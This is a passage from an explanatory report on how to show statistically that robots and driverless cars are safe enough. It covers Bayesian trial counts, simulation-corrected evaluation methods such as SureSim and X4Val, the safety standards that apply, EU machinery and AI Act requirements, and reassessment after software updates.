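Zhao and colleagues applied the method to driverless cars. The ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show that a car's rate of fatal accidents is no worse than that of human drivers. The Bayesian method requires 69 million if the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor starts with 10% confidence.

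The saving depends on the robot not failing. If it fails one of the kitchen jobs, the assessor who started at 90% needs about 990 jobs instead of 76, assuming that no robot of this kind could have an error rate below one in a million. Very reliable robots almost never fail, so a failure is strong evidence that this robot isn't one of them.

The starting confidence needs its own justification, which could come from simulation, from formal verification of a simple safety device such as the spark sensor, or from the record of similar devices that passed the same checks. The formula also assumes independent trials and a constant failure rate. Even if both assumptions hold, no number of failure-free trials can support a limit stricter than the goal.

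Poor records can make a cautious calculation too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that can either miss a danger or raise a false alarm. In one example, recovering 95% confidence after a single error took about a thousand times as many correct decisions when the analysis distinguished the two kinds of error as when it didn't. If the log doesn't record which kind occurred, they advise calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest result.

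### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Testing dangerous situations on a real robot is slow, expensive and unsafe, so Sinha and colleagues expect safety cases for general-purpose robots to rely heavily on simulation and other offline tests. However, simulators introduce errors of their own.

#### SureSim

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for those errors with a method called SureSim. They run some trials both in reality and in a matching simulation, then run many more in simulation alone. A simple version of the estimate is

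real performance ≈ average of the extra simulations + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

If the robot succeeds in 90% of the extra simulations, but its success rate on the paired trials is 8 percentage points lower in reality than in simulation, the estimated real-world success rate is 82%. The method also gives a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, as long as engineers draw the test situations at random from the ones they care about.

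The researchers tested it on a robot arm that moved about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored both partial and full success, and used 60 paired trials in each test.

| Robot model and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, five positions | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three positions | −0.05 | None |

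In the last row, simulated scores did not predict real ones, so simulation added nothing. Even when the correlation is good, the paired trials limit the precision. In the first row, 700 extra simulations reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate check with π0, the benefit levelled off within 5,000 simulations, although the researchers ran up to 50,000.

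#### X4Val

Real trials can be hard to reproduce exactly in simulation. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) does not need each real trial to be paired with a simulated one. It trains a network on data from simulations, older versions of the robot or other places to predict the outcome from the starting situation. It then corrects the network's average prediction using real results that the network did not train on, much as SureSim corrects its simulations.

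For a robot arm that stacked blocks, combining 5,000 simulated attempts with 100 real ones and 200 photographs of starting positions consistently reduced the variance of the estimated success rate. The largest reduction, 38.4%, came from a driving study that used 200 tests of the current software and 1,000 of each of five earlier versions. The resulting estimate was as precise as one from about 325 tests of the current software alone, but the 200 tests took place in a simulator that stood in for the real world. In another driving study, data from the United States reduced the variance of estimates for Germany by 15–20%.

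The correction must use situations from the place where the robot will work. X4Val's confidence intervals also rely on a large-sample approximation. Badithela and colleagues found that the intervals of a similar earlier method could become less reliable as they added simulations.

#### What these methods leave out

Both methods estimate average performance, which is of limited use for rare disasters. If a robot starts a fire once in 10,000 jobs, 60 real trials have only a 0.6% chance of including one. Without a fire in the trials, the correction can't show whether the simulator models fires accurately.

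Simulators that learn from video have similar limits. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found that such models tended to underestimate real performance before fine-tuning, and that their correlation with real results rose to 0.87 afterward. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes a simulator that scored robots slightly too high. Either simulator may be accurate enough for choosing between two robot models, but a safety claim needs the actual failure rate. Rankings can also be wrong, because a new controller may reach states that the simulator has not learned or exploit the simulator's mistakes, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns.

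### What standards and European law require

The most detailed standards for this problem come from the field of driverless vehicles. Salako and Muhammad describe how these standards fit together with ISO 26262, which covers faults in electrical and electronic systems.

- **ISO 21448** covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, and the work continues after release. In these terms, the gold-rimmed bowl is an unknown hazardous scenario until somebody finds it.
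- **UL 4600** sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address and how to examine its evidence. It does not set a pass mark for performance.
- **ISO/PAS 8800** adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles and gives guidance on building safety claims for them.

A kitchen robot's builder could borrow their methods, but would still have to justify an acceptable rate of fires.

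On 20 January 2027, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive for new machines. Manufacturers will have to consider hazards that could arise as a machine's behaviour evolves. The regulation also requires an independent body to assess self-evolving machine-learning components that perform safety functions. Many domestic appliances come under other product rules, so a robot in a restaurant kitchen may face different requirements from the same robot in a home.

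The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classes an AI safety component as high-risk when the law covering the product requires an independent assessment. For high-risk systems, it requires risk management throughout the system's life, a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitoring after sale. These duties were originally due to apply to AI in such products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest. They do not yet apply under either timetable. Neither regulation sets a maximum failure rate.

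### When a robot or its surroundings change

The test results above describe one version of a robot in one range of conditions. A new vision model might recognise enamel better and glass worse, and a robot tested in family homes may encounter different bowls in a student residence. Salako and Muhammad therefore limit their results to the period between significant updates or changes of environment.

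Evidence from before a change can still count if engineers have good reason to think the change did no harm. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing an updated car needs after the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. The goal is again to show with 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a fatality |
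|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The same figures apply to a move to another city. The figure in the last row is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed from the start, because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met its goal but believes only that the new one is probably no worse. An assessor who has direct evidence about the new version, such as a fresh verification of its safety device, should use that as well.

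European law also treats some changes as a reason for reassessment. Under the new machinery regulation, a software change can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk that calls for new protective measures.

Rueß recommends continuous assurance, in which engineers treat the safety case as provisional at release and revise it with evidence from operation. They can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it to a few robots first and expanding only as those robots run without problems. Runtime monitors can supply some of the evidence, and Sinha and colleagues want the results sorted by severity so that a spilled drink counts less than a fire.

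A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, because an owner may take out a metal bowl the robot put in the microwave and never mention it. When the robot stops itself, a safe outcome doesn't prove that stopping was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe reconstructing what would have happened if it hadn't stopped, but the answer depends on the model used.

For the kitchen robot, engineers could instead have people check a random sample of the bowls it heated without asking. If they checked 300 independent jobs after an update and found no errors, they would renew the claim that the error rate is at most 1%. If they found an error, they would check more jobs or withdraw the claim.
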